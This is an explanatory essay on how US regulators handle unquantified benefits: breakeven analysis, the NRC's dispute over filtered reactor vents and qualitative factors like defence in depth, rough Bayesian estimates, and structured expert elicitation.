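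Sometimes the number regulators lack is the dollar value of a benefit. For the 2010 accessibility standards, the Department of Justice estimated that people with disabilities would use the enlarged toilet rooms with outward-opening doors 677 million times a year. The requirement's estimated costs exceeded its quantified benefits by $32.6 million a year, so it would break even if users valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under 5 cents a visit. For rooms with inward-opening doors, which cost more to alter and would serve fewer people, the breakeven value was about $2.20 a visit.

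Almost anybody would agree that using a toilet safely and without help is worth 5 cents. But Sunstein warns that dividing a cost into small enough pieces can make it look trivial. For an employee who uses the toilet twice a day, 300 days a year, $2 a visit adds up to $1,200 a year. It is harder to judge whether $1,200 a year is worth paying than whether one visit is worth $2, although the total is the same.

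The otter example has the same problem. Legal Planet points out that people might answer differently if asked to approve $5 million for 1,000 otters than if ten million people were each asked to contribute 50 cents. They might give a third answer if asked about stewardship of nature. An agency can guard against this by reporting the total, the amount per beneficiary and the amount per payer together, so that no single framing determines the answer.

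### Sunstein's defence

Sunstein argues that people already reason this way in ordinary life. Suppose an investor is deciding whether to buy flats that she would need to rent out for more than $800 a month, and she knows that worse flats nearby rent for $900. That $900 is a lower bound on her rent, and it is above her threshold, so she can buy without knowing the exact rent.

He therefore wants agencies to look first for upper and lower bounds on a rule's benefits. An agency should adopt the rule if even the lowest plausible benefit exceeds the cost, and reject it if even the highest falls short. Partial information may be enough to judge a rule. A rule that costs $200 million and slightly improves 20 small, little-used lakes costs $10 million per lake, which would be hard to defend. If it substantially improves 200,000 bodies of water, some of them large, it costs $1,000 for each and the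 case for it becomes plausible, even though nobody has put a dollar value on the improvement in either example.

When an agency has no bound of its own, Sunstein suggests using one from effects that officials have already valued in dollars. The value of a statistical life, about $9 million when he wrote, can serve as an upper bound for non-fatal injuries. The Environmental Protection Agency had also valued a non-fatal heart attack at between $100,000 and $200,000, and an emergency visit for asthma at $430.

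Sunstein applies breakeven analysis to a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. On most reasonable assumptions, the rule's costs exceeded its monetized benefits by at least $200 million. The Department of Transportation justified it partly by citing the anguish of parents who run over their own children and the greater ease of parking, but did not calculate what these would have to be worth for the rule to break even. Some research suggests that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, twice the standard figure, which would add $45 million to the benefits. Sunstein proposes valuing the convenience at no less than $30 per car. At $30, about 5.2 million newly equipped cars would cover the remaining $155 million.

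The example shows how much a bound can help, but also that the bound needs evidence. Sunstein notes that a camera would add around $45 to the cost of many cars and that many buyers did not seem willing to pay it. A critic could infer that those buyers valued convenience and safety together at less than $45, which would make $30 for convenience alone look high. Sunstein replies that people may not have known how useful cameras were until they had them. He may be right, but the department would have had to support that psychological claim.

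Sunstein's hardest case is a rule to prevent a financial crisis. He supposes that the rule would cost between $300 million and $5 billion, and that estimates of the damage from a crisis run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. To break even, the rule must lower the probability of a crisis by 1 in 30 if its cost is highest and the damage smallest, but by only 1 in 170,000 if its cost is lowest and the damage largest. A threshold that can vary by a factor of more than 5,000 gives officials very little guidance. Sunstein calls a 1-in-30 reduction from a single rule "both high and speculative", and he accepts that in some cases no form of breakeven analysis may be realistic.

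He concedes that when agencies have neither bounds nor useful comparisons, the method "may not be a great deal more than a conclusion or a hunch". He still thinks they should use it. An agency that says a rule is worthwhile if it prevents one attack every 50 years has stated an assumption that others can examine and officials can revisit as evidence comes in. He also argues that agencies need not prove their case before acting, because the benefits could be very large and it can be rational to buy insurance without knowing the odds.

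The argument about transparency is persuasive, but officials can learn much less from experience when events are rare. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance each year and a rule cuts that to 0.5 percent. The chance of no attack in ten years would be about 90 percent without the rule and about 95 percent with it, so officials would learn almost nothing from ten years without an attack about whether the rule had worked. They could learn more from indirect evidence, such as whether hired testers find it harder to break into a pipeline's control system.

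### Farber's objections

In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein's article, Farber (2014) accepts that breakeven analysis is useful when officials have reliable bounds, but doubts that they often will. Agencies turn to the method when the evidence is too poor for a best estimate, and he sees little reason to assume that the same evidence will support a reliable upper or lower bound.

Farber thinks officials are particularly bad at imagining disasters. They failed to anticipate that terrorists would fly aircraft into buildings, that deep-water oil rigs would have massive blowouts and that a tsunami could lead to reactor meltdowns. Groups tend to suppress dissent, people give too little weight to future losses, and an agency that has approved many similar projects without an accident may start to treat the risk as zero. He adds that White House reviewers face the same pressures, and that their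 habit of restraining agencies may make them underrate risks that nobody has quantified well.

A related mistake is to ask only whether the benefits will probably exceed the threshold. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year, and officials think it has a 95 percent chance of preventing $20 million of harm a year and a 5 percent chance of preventing $4 billion. The rule will most likely fall far short of breaking even, yet its expected benefit is $219 million a year, more than twice its cost. Farber worries that bounds encourage officials to cut off the unlikely, disastrous end of the range, which accounts for over 90 percent of the expected benefit in this example. The formula does not require that error, and Sunstein tells agencies to use expected values where they can, but the error is easy to make when an agency publishes only one scenario and one threshold.

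Farber's second objection is to using familiar prices as a guide. Sunstein had written that it would be hard to defend valuing a modest improvement in water quality as highly as a human life. Farber imagines that people would pay about 25 cents, the price of one cigarette, to keep a gallon of some pollutant out of a lake. If ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons a day, stopping them is worth $30,000 a day, or about $11 million a year, which is more than the $9 million value of a statistical life. The $9 million comes from the extra wages that workers want for small risks, while the value of a clean lake comes from fisheries, tourism and the pleasure of looking at it. Farber likens comparing the two values to "comparing the weight of an apple with the color of an orange".

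This objection is right about lakes and otters but weaker for injuries. It is reasonable to assume that a person would pay less to avoid a small risk of a broken leg than to avoid an equal risk of death, and both amounts measure what she would pay to reduce a risk of physical harm. An agency can therefore use the value of a statistical life as a ceiling on the value of preventing an injury, but it needs separate evidence for dignity, ecosystems or public fear.

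Farber also thinks the method encourages officials to compare one proposal with doing nothing. When the prison rape standards easily passed their breakeven test, several commenters asked the Department of Justice to make them stricter. It refused, partly because states might not fully carry out more expensive standards. Farber finds this unconvincing, since a state that ignored part of a standard would avoid that part's cost as well as lose its benefit. Presidential orders tell agencies to choose the alternative with the greatest net benefits, and a rule that clears its threshold by a wide margin may be too weak. The remedy is to calculate a threshold for each step up in stringency, as with the extra $104 million in the pipeline and rail rule.

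Farber's last complaint is that a threshold can make a decision look objective when it depends on whether an administration favours precaution or dislikes regulation. He would rather have elected leaders and their appointees defend that choice openly, with guidance from the statute. In the prison case, Congress had called for zero tolerance of rape, which he takes as a reason to resolve doubts in favour of protection. He also notes that Sunstein cites no experiments or follow-up studies showing that breakeven analysis leads to better decisions than a careful description in words. Farber has none showing the opposite, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

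He suggests several alternatives that might supply the missing figures, including surveys of the public and structured interviews with experts. Revesz similarly objects that agencies settle for a threshold when they could have attempted an estimate.

Neither man disputes the division, and Farber also grants that breakeven analysis gives the same answer as more elaborate methods whenever all the plausible outcomes lie on one side of the threshold. An agency should therefore publish the range it considers plausible next to the threshold, with reasons for both ends. This is difficult for events with few precedents, and more so for the unprecedented catastrophes that AI rules are meant to prevent, but without the range readers cannot tell whether the plausible outcomes all lie on one side.

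Suppose experts thought that, without TSA's freight rail rule, a $10 billion attack would happen between once every 20 years and once every 500 years, and that the rule would prevent 30 to 70 percent of such attacks. The expected benefit would then be between $6 million and $350 million a year. The rule would be worth adopting if it cost $5 million a year, but not if it cost $400 million. TSA's freight requirements cost $98 million, well within the range of benefits, so the breakeven calculation would not settle whether they were worth adopting.

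## Qualitative factors, and the nuclear regulator's dispute over them

When a rule's plausible benefits fall on both sides of its breakeven threshold, officials often decide by considering qualitative factors, which an agency describes in words and weighs by judgement, without a number. The grief of the victims' families is a qualitative factor in the van battery example.

How much a decision depends on a qualitative factor varies with the quantified costs and benefits. The van cut-off would prevent deaths valued at $142 million a year. If it cost $120 million, that benefit would justify it, and the families' grief would only supplement the case. If it cost exactly $142 million, grief would be a tie-breaker, and even a small value would be enough. At the actual cost of $160 million, grief is the deciding ground, because nothing else can cover the $18 million gap. A qualitative factor is also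 the deciding ground when an agency has quantified a rule's costs but none of its benefits.

After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) argued for a long time about whether qualitative factors could be the deciding reason for a rule. Five commissioners appointed by the president head the agency and vote on its rules, advised by a staff of engineers and analysts. In 2012 the staff recommended equipment whose quantified benefits were less than a tenth of its cost.

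### Vents and filters

The tsunami at Fukushima knocked out the power that operators needed to cool the reactors. Pressure built up inside the containments, the sealed structures meant to hold in radioactive material, and three of them failed. Thirty-one American reactors had similar containment designs, called Mark I and Mark II. Operators can relieve the pressure through a vent, but once fuel has melted, the escaping gas is radioactive. A filter on the vent, often a tank of water, catches most of the radioactive particles.

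In March 2012 the NRC ordered all 31 reactors to have reliable vents, mainly to help prevent the fuel from melting. In November the staff sent the commissioners a paper known as SECY-12-0157, on whether to go further. NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, which forms part of it, compares four courses:

- leave the March order as it was
- strengthen the vents so that they would still work after fuel had melted, for about $2 million per reactor
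- strengthen the vents and add filters, for about $15 million per reactor
- set a standard for containing radioactive material and let each plant work out how to meet it

The industry and the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, preferred the flexible standard. The staff thought it would work but take too long, according to *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents* (Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, 2012).

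For their best estimate, the staff assumed that each reactor would have a relevant accident twice in 100,000 years of operation. On that basis, a filtered vent would reduce the expected radiation dose to people within 50 miles by a combined 8.2 rem a year (the rem is a unit of dose). NRC guidance valued each rem avoided at $2,000. The reactors had an average of 25 years left on their licences, so the staff discounted the benefit over that period at 3 percent:

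8.2 × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) / 0.03 ≈ $290,000

The other benefits came from similar calculations:

| Per reactor | Stronger vent | Stronger vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Workers' health | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Property outside the plant | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Property at the plant | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| Total benefits | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
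| Total costs | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
| Shortfall | $1.2 million | $14.8 million |

For all 31 reactors, the filters' shortfall comes to about $460 million.

The staff then tested less favourable assumptions about safety. With accidents ten times as frequent, the stronger vent's benefits easily exceeded its costs, but the filter's benefits were still $2.7 million less than its costs. The filter showed a net benefit, of $353,000, only when the staff also doubled the dollar value of avoiding a rem. They nevertheless wrote that the higher accident frequency was enough to make the filter marginally cost-effective.

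The damage estimate mattered just as much. One accident the staff modelled contaminated 72 square kilometres and caused $850 million in property damage outside the plant. In a much more pessimistic simulation, the economic cost was $33 billion. At that level of damage, the filter's protection of property would be worth $11.6 million per reactor. Even with a similarly pessimistic estimate of $2.8 million for the public health benefit, total benefits would be about $14.8 million, still less than the filter's cost.

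The breakeven formula gives a threshold that is easier to judge. The filter's cost is equivalent to about $917,000 a year for 25 years. At two accidents per 100,000 years, the filter breaks even if it averts about $46 billion of harm per accident, twelve times what the staff's best estimates imply. The Government Accountability Office wrote in *NRC Needs to Improve Its Cost Estimates by Incorporating More Best Practices* (2014) that Japan could expect Fukushima to cost tens of billions of dollars. The threshold is therefore not absurd, but a filter would avert only part of the cost of such an accident.

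### Defence in depth and ten other factors

Because the quantitative analysis did not justify filters, the staff turned to eleven qualitative factors. The most important was defence in depth, the practice of relying on several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster. At a reactor, the layers are preventing fuel damage, containing radioactive material if prevention fails, and evacuating or sheltering people if containment fails. AI developers have since borrowed the term for their own safeguards.

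Containment was the weak layer in these reactors. An earlier study of one Mark I plant had estimated that its containment would fail in about three-quarters of accidents that damaged the core. The NRC had accepted this partly because the reactors have many ways of pumping water into the core, which makes core damage less likely. But at Fukushima, a long loss of power disabled many of the cooling systems, and the containments failed as predicted.

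A strong second layer of protection limits the harm from mistakes in estimating the first. Suppose core damage happens twice in 100,000 years and containment then fails three-quarters of the time, so that large releases happen 1.5 times in 100,000 years. If analysts have underestimated core damage by a factor of ten, the true figure for large releases is 15. With a containment that fails only one time in ten, the same mistake would raise the figure from 0.2 to 2. Analysts could have put at least a rough number on this advantage, because it comes from ordinary arithmetic.

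Other factors covered things the calculations had left out. The staff had modelled an accident at one reactor at a time, although the tsunami led to core damage at three of the six reactors at Fukushima. The staff also thought operators would hesitate less to open a vent if they knew a filter would catch most of the radioactive material. Some factors, though, overlapped with benefits already in the table. For example, the staff argued that filters would ease concerns about people returning home, but the property estimate already included the loss of homes and businesses.

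The staff counted uncertainty as a reason to act. They published results for accidents ten times as frequent as expected but not for accidents less frequent than expected, explaining that benefits would shrink in proportion. They also counted foreign practice in favour of new requirements, since most countries with Mark I or Mark II reactors already had filters or planned to install them. Consistency with the treatment of other reactor types counted against new requirements, as did a 1985 policy that operating plants needed no further action on severe accidents unless significant new safety information emerged.

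The staff concluded that the numbers and the qualitative factors together best supported filters. They said they could not assign values to the factors, but they did not state that the factors would have to be worth $14.8 million per reactor. In its notes of a May 2014 public meeting, the NRC acknowledged that the paper had not discussed how its numbers related to its qualitative factors.

The staff should also have evaluated the step from stronger vents to filters separately. That step cost $14.1 million per reactor and added less than $600,000 in quantified benefits. Several of the qualitative factors could do little to justify it, because stronger vents alone would relieve pressure and remove hydrogen, the gas that exploded at Fukushima. The case for adding filters rested mainly on smaller radioactive releases and greater confidence that the system would work in many kinds of accident.

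### The vote and the cost estimate

On March 19, 2013, the commissioners approved the stronger vents without ordering filters. They gave the staff a year to produce a technical basis for a separate rule on filtering (NRC 2013). The staff were to study filters and ways to get a similar effect from existing equipment, with a final rule due by March 2017, according to Power Magazine. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, praised the delay. Senator Barbara Boxer said the commissioners should have followed safety experts' advice, according to ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation*.

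The stronger vents had also failed the quantified test, so the vote was not a rejection of qualitative factors. In NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors*, the staff cited defence in depth, hydrogen control, external events such as earthquakes, and severe accident management as grounds for the vent order. These factors had to make up for a shortfall of $1.2 million per reactor in the quantified test, about a twelfth of the shortfall for filters.

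The shortfall between the filters' quantified benefits and their cost was uncertain. Industry representatives thought filters would cost two to three times the staff's estimate. If each cost $45 million, the shortfall would be nearly $45 million per reactor instead of $14.8 million. Senator David Vitter and Representative Fred Upton asked GAO to examine the NRC's cost estimating, and in December 2014 GAO found the filter estimate "not reliable". The estimate partly met GAO's standards for being comprehensive, well documented and accurate, but met none of its standards for credibility. The staff had not documented step by step how they reached the figure, or analysed how much uncertainty might change it.

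GAO did not show that the true cost was higher. No American reactor of this type had installed a filter, so the auditors had no actual costs to compare. But GAO's finding weakened the staff's argument, because the commissioners could not know how much the qualitative factors had to be worth for the benefits to match the cost.

### SECY-14-0087

The commissioners had also told the staff to ask for detailed guidance on qualitative factors in general. The staff responded in August 2014 with *Qualitative Consideration of Factors in the Development of Regulatory Analyses and Backfit Analyses* (SECY-14-0087). (A backfit is a new requirement for an existing plant.) They wrote that analysts use such factors when they lack data, methods or agreed measures, and defended the practice as consistent with the NRC's own rules and with Circular A-4.

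NRC staff often relied on qualitative factors. They listed 15 regulatory actions in which these factors had justified a decision that the quantified costs and benefits alone might not have justified. One was a 2009 security rule for power reactors, with costs of $590 million to $857 million, depending on the discount rate. The staff had not quantified its benefits because they lacked the information and models to estimate how much the rule would reduce the risk to the public. The commissioners did not always agree to such measures, and they refused to issue a letter on fire safety that had a quantified net cost of $53 million to $67 million.

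The staff conceded that people thought analysts could use qualitative factors arbitrarily without instructions on how to weigh them. Two analysts with the same evidence might make different recommendations. The staff proposed methods for analysts to choose from, including breakeven analysis, upper and lower bounds, and formal decision tools. They admitted that the judgements would remain subjective and that a formal procedure might make them look objective.

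NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Regulatory Policies and Practices Subcommittee* (2014), a meeting transcript, shows committee members questioning the staff closely. John Stetkar asked whether qualitative factors were "simply a surrogate for laziness" about uncertainties that analysts could quantify. He said he might have made a different decision if someone had told him in 2006 that he had a 3 percent chance of losing 40 percent of his wealth, instead of telling him that things would probably be fine. Fred Schofer of the NRC staff called the criticism unusually harsh. He argued that words may be better than numbers when the range of possible values is wide enough, and that the staff did not always have the resources for more research.

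William Shack, a consultant to the committee, applied the same criticism to filters. The staff had indicated which accident frequencies were more likely. They had also said the consequences could be ten times as large as estimated, but not how likely that was. This is the best objection to the filter analysis, because a tenfold increase in damage matters much more if its probability is 20 percent than if it is 0.1 percent, and the commissioners couldn't tell which was closer to the staff's view.

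The full committee still recommended that the staff go ahead, and asked them not to treat numbers and words as separate kinds of analysis. At a meeting of the commissioners in October 2014, committee member Harold Ray said that choosing which costs and benefits to count always takes judgement. The NRC's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, agreed. She called the contrast between numbers and words misguided, and described the views that agencies collect from experts as "dressy opinions" (NRC, 2014). Stetkar replied that questioning experts through a structured process is much better than guessing.

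Commissioner Kristine Svinicki was more sceptical. The staff had been unable to give the committee a single definition of a qualitative factor, and she doubted that one method could suit everything from security to fire safety. She thought the staff should quantify what they could and let the commissioners balance public goals, because Congress had created a commission for that purpose. She also suggested that the staff might do better to fix their cost estimates, which were sometimes too low by a factor of ten.

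Svinicki was right that somebody accountable should make the final judgement, but that does not reduce the need for analysis. The commissioners would have had more control over the decision if the staff had told them how large the gap was and which factors applied only to filters. Stetkar's demand for numbers was reasonable for reactor accidents, which engineers can model. He accepted that numbers would be much harder to produce for security, or for telling the public about the routes of nuclear shipments.

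Representative Fred Upton and other members of Congress corresponded with the NRC about the proposal before the commissioners voted on it (NRC, *Letter to Representative Fred Upton, et al*, 2014). In their response to the staff on March 4, 2015, the commissioners approved new guidance but wanted analysts to quantify effects as far as possible and to rely on qualitative factors only in limited cases, when a lack of data or methods made numbers impractical. When members of Congress asked in August 2015 how many pending rules used qualitative factors, NRC (2015) named only one, on standards for reactor safety systems, and said that the rule also had a quantitative justification. The staff's 2017 draft of the revised guidelines included an appendix of methods for assessing qualitative factors.

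That same month, the commissioners told the staff to stop work on the filtering rule, according to *Hardened Vents and Filtration* (Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, 2017). The stronger vents remained mandatory, but filters were not required.

Two executive orders in 2025 affect future disputes over qualitative factors. The NRC had analysed costs and benefits voluntarily since 1976, but the February order on independent agencies made its significant rules subject to White House review. In May, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. He told it to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety, and to use data-backed thresholds that focus on credible, realistic risks. This makes it harder for the NRC to base a decision on defence in depth, which is partly meant to protect against accidents that existing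 data do not predict.

### Measures that need no cost analysis

The NRC can avoid comparing costs and benefits by finding that a measure is necessary for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, a standard from the Atomic Energy Act. Under the NRC's backfit rule, a new requirement for an existing plant must normally increase safety substantially, and the increase must justify the cost. Neither test applies if the plant needs the measure for adequate protection, or if the commissioners are redefining what counts as adequate.

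The NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The filter paper added that the agency should make this decision independently, and should not invoke adequate protection because a measure has failed a cost-benefit test.

The NRC's two orders on vents show how the classification determines whether it must justify a requirement's cost. In March 2012 it ordered reliable vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that their benefits justified their cost. In June 2013 it ordered the same plants to ensure that those vents would still work after fuel had melted. It treated this change as a safety improvement beyond adequate protection, so it had to justify the cost.

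For filters, the staff also chose the route that required a cost comparison. Evacuation had kept radiation doses at Fukushima low, and much of the harm a filter would prevent was contamination of land and property. The NRC did not count economic damage when deciding what adequate protection required. It had traditionally applied that standard to measures that prevent core damage and to emergency planning, but it had no formal criteria for how strong containment had to be relative to prevention.

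Adequate protection has no numerical definition, and the commissioners have discretion over where to set it. The NRC's guidelines suggest considering adequate protection when a change would alter the frequency of core damage by more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and containment would fail more than one time in ten. This does not help with filters, because they do not change how often cores melt. Officials therefore still have to judge how much safety is enough, even though the exemption removes the need to price a benefit. The exemption may also discourage them from setting a high standard, because once they call a measure necessary, they cannot reject it as too expensive.

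### Dignity in the prison rape rule

Defence in depth is a proxy for facts that engineers do not know well, such as how often several safeguards will fail together. Dignity, by contrast, is a moral factor, and better data cannot settle what it is worth. In its 2012 rule on prison rape, the Department of Justice named human dignity, equity and fairness among the benefits it could not monetize but still had to consider.

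The department did not need to count dignity to justify the standards' costs, because the breakeven threshold was already very low without it. Someone who gave dignity no weight could still support the rule. A moral factor such as dignity can make preventing a rape more valuable, but it could not have replaced the missing evidence that the standards would prevent rapes.

Some gains in dignity do not depend on that evidence. The standards also restrict searches of prisoners by staff of the opposite sex, which protects prisoners from humiliation even where no assault would have followed. For the assaults themselves, an agency has to avoid counting dignity twice, because some of the people who said in a survey what they would pay to prevent a rape were probably already thinking of the victim's dignity.

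In the 2010 accessibility standards, by contrast, the department decided on larger toilet rooms because of dignity and independence, and showed how much these had to be worth per visit to justify the rooms. The NRC's staff could have done the same for filters. Their shortfall of $14.8 million equals about $840,000 a year at each reactor for 25 years. Engineers could have tested whether an independent barrier was worth that by estimating how often the other layers might fail. The value of dignity can't be tested this way, so an agency has to defend its judgement by its reasons and by what Congress asked it to protect. Courts often accept such reasons if the agency explains them.

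## Rough estimates in place of silence

An agency can guess the size of an unmeasured benefit, publish the guess and correct it as evidence comes in, instead of describing the benefit in words. Masur and Posner (2016) make the fullest case for this in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*. They want a figure even for effects that agencies consider unquantifiable, and they began by checking how often agencies leave the figures out.

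### A survey of 106 rules

The survey covers all 106 major rules (those above the $100 million threshold) that 14 federal agencies issued from 2010 to 2013:

| What the agency monetized | Rules |
|---|---|
| All costs and benefits | 2 |
| Some costs and some benefits | 48 |
| Costs but no benefits | 36 |
| Benefits but no costs | 9 |
| Neither | 11 |

In 47 of the rules, or 44 percent, the agency gave no figure for benefits. The problem has persisted. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites a White House count of 30 major rules from fiscal year 2023, excluding those that mainly redistribute federal money. Agencies did not quantify either costs or benefits for 36.7 percent of them.

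Agencies usually blamed a lack of evidence, citing missing data or inadequate models in 77 of the 106 rules. They claimed in only nine that an effect was unquantifiable in principle. For six of those nine, the agencies cited values such as dignity and equity, but Masur and Posner found that all six rules also had ordinary economic benefits that the agencies could have counted. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission widened the legal definition of disability in 2011, so that more workers could ask their employers for adjustments. One commenter submitted research that valued such adjustments at $1,000 to $5,500 per worker, but the commission did not estimate their total value.

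Agencies often already had some of the data they needed for a rough estimate. After the BP oil spill of 2010, the Department of the Interior tightened safety rules for deepwater wells. It noted one catastrophic spill in 4,123 wells but did not estimate what preventing another would be worth. By early 2013 the spill had cost BP $42.2 billion, which Masur and Posner consider a reasonable estimate of the damage. On those figures, the expected loss is about $10 million per well, so a rule that prevented a quarter of such spills would be worth about $2.5 million per well. A rate based on one accident is very uncertain, but the department could at least have compared that sum with the cost of the new equipment.

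Masur and Posner conclude that missing figures almost certainly hide both excessive and inadequate regulation. Their survey can't show how much of either there is without those figures. It does show that the rules with no monetized benefits were mostly less expensive. The 36 with only monetized costs averaged about $150 million, compared with $750 million for the 48 with partial figures for both costs and benefits. But the survey includes only rules that agencies issued, so it misses any that officials dropped because nobody had quantified the benefits. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, told Masur and Posner that people used to think the agency would "stack the deck" against regulation by quantifying only effects on health. Masur and Posner could not verify this.

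### Guessing and updating

To explain their proposal, Masur and Posner imagine a factory that starts using a chemical, X. Huge doses give rats cancer, and some people exposed to X have developed cancer, but nobody has studied whether X was the cause. An official at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration wants the factory to provide masks, which would cost $1 million. An economist at OIRA objects that the benefits are zero, since no study has found any.

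The official has dealt with dangerous chemicals for decades, and the two professors think she should say what she believes. She guesses that 1 percent of the 100 exposed workers will die of cancer, and that half of them will have ten headaches a year, each worth $20 to avoid. At $6 million per life, her estimate is:

- 100 × 1% × $6 million = $6,000,000 for deaths
- 50 × 10 × $20 = $10,000 for headaches

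The masks are therefore worth about six times their cost. Statisticians call a guess like hers a prior, a probability someone assigns before seeing new evidence. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising it.

Suppose her 1 percent is the average of two possibilities that she considers equally likely: X is harmless, or it kills 2 percent of the people exposed. A study then follows 100 workers abroad who handled X without masks, and finds no deaths from this cancer. If X is harmless, that result was certain (ignoring other causes of the cancer). If X kills 2 percent, the chance of no deaths was 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. The probability that X is dangerous is now

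(0.5 × 0.13) / (0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.12

This lowers the expected death rate from 1 percent to about 0.23 percent, and the value of the masks falls to about $1.4 million, which is still more than they cost. If a second study of the same size also finds no deaths, the value falls to about $0.2 million and the masks are no longer worth buying.

Masur and Posner would let agencies use "pure guesswork or intuition" when they have nothing better, as long as they admit it and say how confident they are. Each rule would commit the agency to reviewing its assumptions, perhaps after one year or five. If the rule failed a cost-benefit test using the revised figures, the agency would have to amend or repeal it. If two agencies valued the same harm differently, OIRA would resolve the conflict. It would also check how accurate each agency's guesses had been, and might give less deference to agencies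 that often revised them.

That last suggestion could discourage agencies from revising their guesses, since they would lose credibility each time they did. OIRA would do better to check whether an agency's errors mostly favour its own rules. Either task would be a lot of work for such a small office.

The proposal works best when regulators can gather evidence quickly. In 2012 the Department of Agriculture set nutrition standards for school lunches, at a cost of about $3.2 billion, without putting a dollar value on any of the benefits. Masur and Posner would have the department estimate how many children would eat the new lunches instead of throwing them away, how much their diet and health would improve, and what that was worth. It could then survey schools, or give the new lunches to only some children at first and compare the groups. Regulators get much less feedback from a rule against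 a rare disaster. Even with chemical X, once every worker wears a mask, officials can't learn what happens to workers without one.

The two professors also reject Sunstein's use of breakeven analysis, which they call "idle" once an agency has estimated every cost and benefit. Their objection goes too far, because a threshold shows how wrong a guess can be before the decision changes. The masks break even at a death rate of about 0.17 percent, so they would be worth buying even if the official's first guess were almost six times too high.

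### Effects that agencies learned to price

Some rough estimates improve enough to become standard figures. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, argues that "unquantifiable" benefits are those that nobody has quantified yet. His main examples are the value of a statistical life and the social cost of carbon.

Banzhaf, in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the crucial step in developing the concept. In 1968, Schelling asked what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, instead of what a life is worth.

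The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Analysts model how much warming the tonne will cause and how that will affect harvests, health and property, then discount the losses to the present. Under President Obama, a group of federal agencies settled on a central value of $21.40 a tonne, with a range from $4.70 to $64.90. A later update raised the estimate by at least half. The agencies published an uncertain figure and then revised it, which is close to what Masur and Posner recommend.

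Revesz gives the federal government much of the credit for such advances because it paid for research. He worried about threats in Congress to cut funding for the social sciences. He accepts that breakeven analysis is useful when a figure is missing, but calls it second-best and fears that it could divert attention and money from finding the figure, since an agency that can calculate a threshold quickly has less reason to fund a long study.

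The survey supports him, since agencies blamed a lack of evidence far more often than a problem of principle. But his two examples are prices for harms that researchers can observe or model. More research may not produce a reliable probability for an unprecedented event or an attack by an adversary who adapts.

Putting a dollar value on an effect may also change fewer decisions than supporters hope. In *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?*, Hahn and Ritz examined all economically significant federal rules since 2008. They found that valuing carbon dioxide generally did not change how the preferred policy ranked against the status quo, and saw little evidence that it affected the government's choices.

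### Asking experts and testing them

When an agency cannot wait for research, it can ask experts for estimates. The NRC made the first attempt to standardize this in 1975, and found that experts disagreed widely. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe structured expert judgement, a method that tests experts before relying on them. It works as follows:

1. Analysts find specialists, for example by searching the scientific literature and asking senior researchers for names.
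2. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure for every unknown quantity. She should think there is a 5 percent chance that the truth is below her low figure and a 5 percent chance that it is above her high one.
3. The experts answer test questions from their own field in the same form. They don't know the answers, but the analysts do or soon will.
4. Analysts score each expert on how well her ranges fit the true answers, and on how narrow the ranges are.
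5. They combine the experts' estimates, giving more weight to those with better scores and often none to the rest.

An expert who gives such ranges for ten test questions should expect to miss about once. If her ranges are as reliable as she says, she has a 7 percent chance of missing three or more times and a 0.2 percent chance of missing five or more. Narrow ranges are more useful than wide ones, but accuracy counts for much more in the score, so an expert can't make up for frequent misses by narrowing her ranges.

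A study of the Great Lakes shows what the method can add. Ships take on ballast water and discharge it elsewhere, sometimes with foreign species in it. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security limited the living organisms in that water, at a cost of $92 million a year. It estimated benefits of $141 million to $240 million, but said it could not monetize most of the rule's benefits because scientists did not know how likely an invasion was or how much damage it would do. That year, John Rothlisberger and colleagues published estimates of the damage that shipborne species had done in the American part of the Great Lakes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration funded the work, though it was not the official analysis of a rule.

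Nine experts answered 13 test questions about 2006, such as the weight of fish landed and the amount spent on sportfishing, before the government published the figures. They also estimated what those values would have been if the St. Lawrence Seaway, which lets ocean ships into the Great Lakes, had never opened. All nine had strong credentials, but their accuracy scores ranged from about one billionth to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only two experts received any weight in the combined estimates.

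Colson and Cooke report that the weighted estimate scored 0.93 for accuracy, while a simple average of all nine experts scored 0.04. That comparison overstates the advantage of weighting, because the analysts used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to score the result. Both methods gave similar middle estimates of damage, but the simple average had ranges about a third wider.

From the weighted estimates, the researchers put the damage at $138.3 million a year:

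- $106 million for sportfishing, with a 5 percent chance of more than $800 million
- $27 million for power plants, waterworks and others that draw water from the lakes
- $5.3 million for commercial fishing

They left out wildlife watching because the experts' ranges were too wide, which in effect counted it as zero in the total. They extrapolated over 50 years at a 3 percent discount rate and estimated that preventing further invasions would avoid $1.45 billion in losses. The Seaway would save $1.41 billion in transport costs over the same period. Closing it to ocean ships would therefore take 49 years to pay off, while milder measures, such as exchanging ballast water in the deep ocean, would pay off sooner. A regulator could use these results to compare policies, which would be hard if the paper had said only that invasive species cause significant harm.

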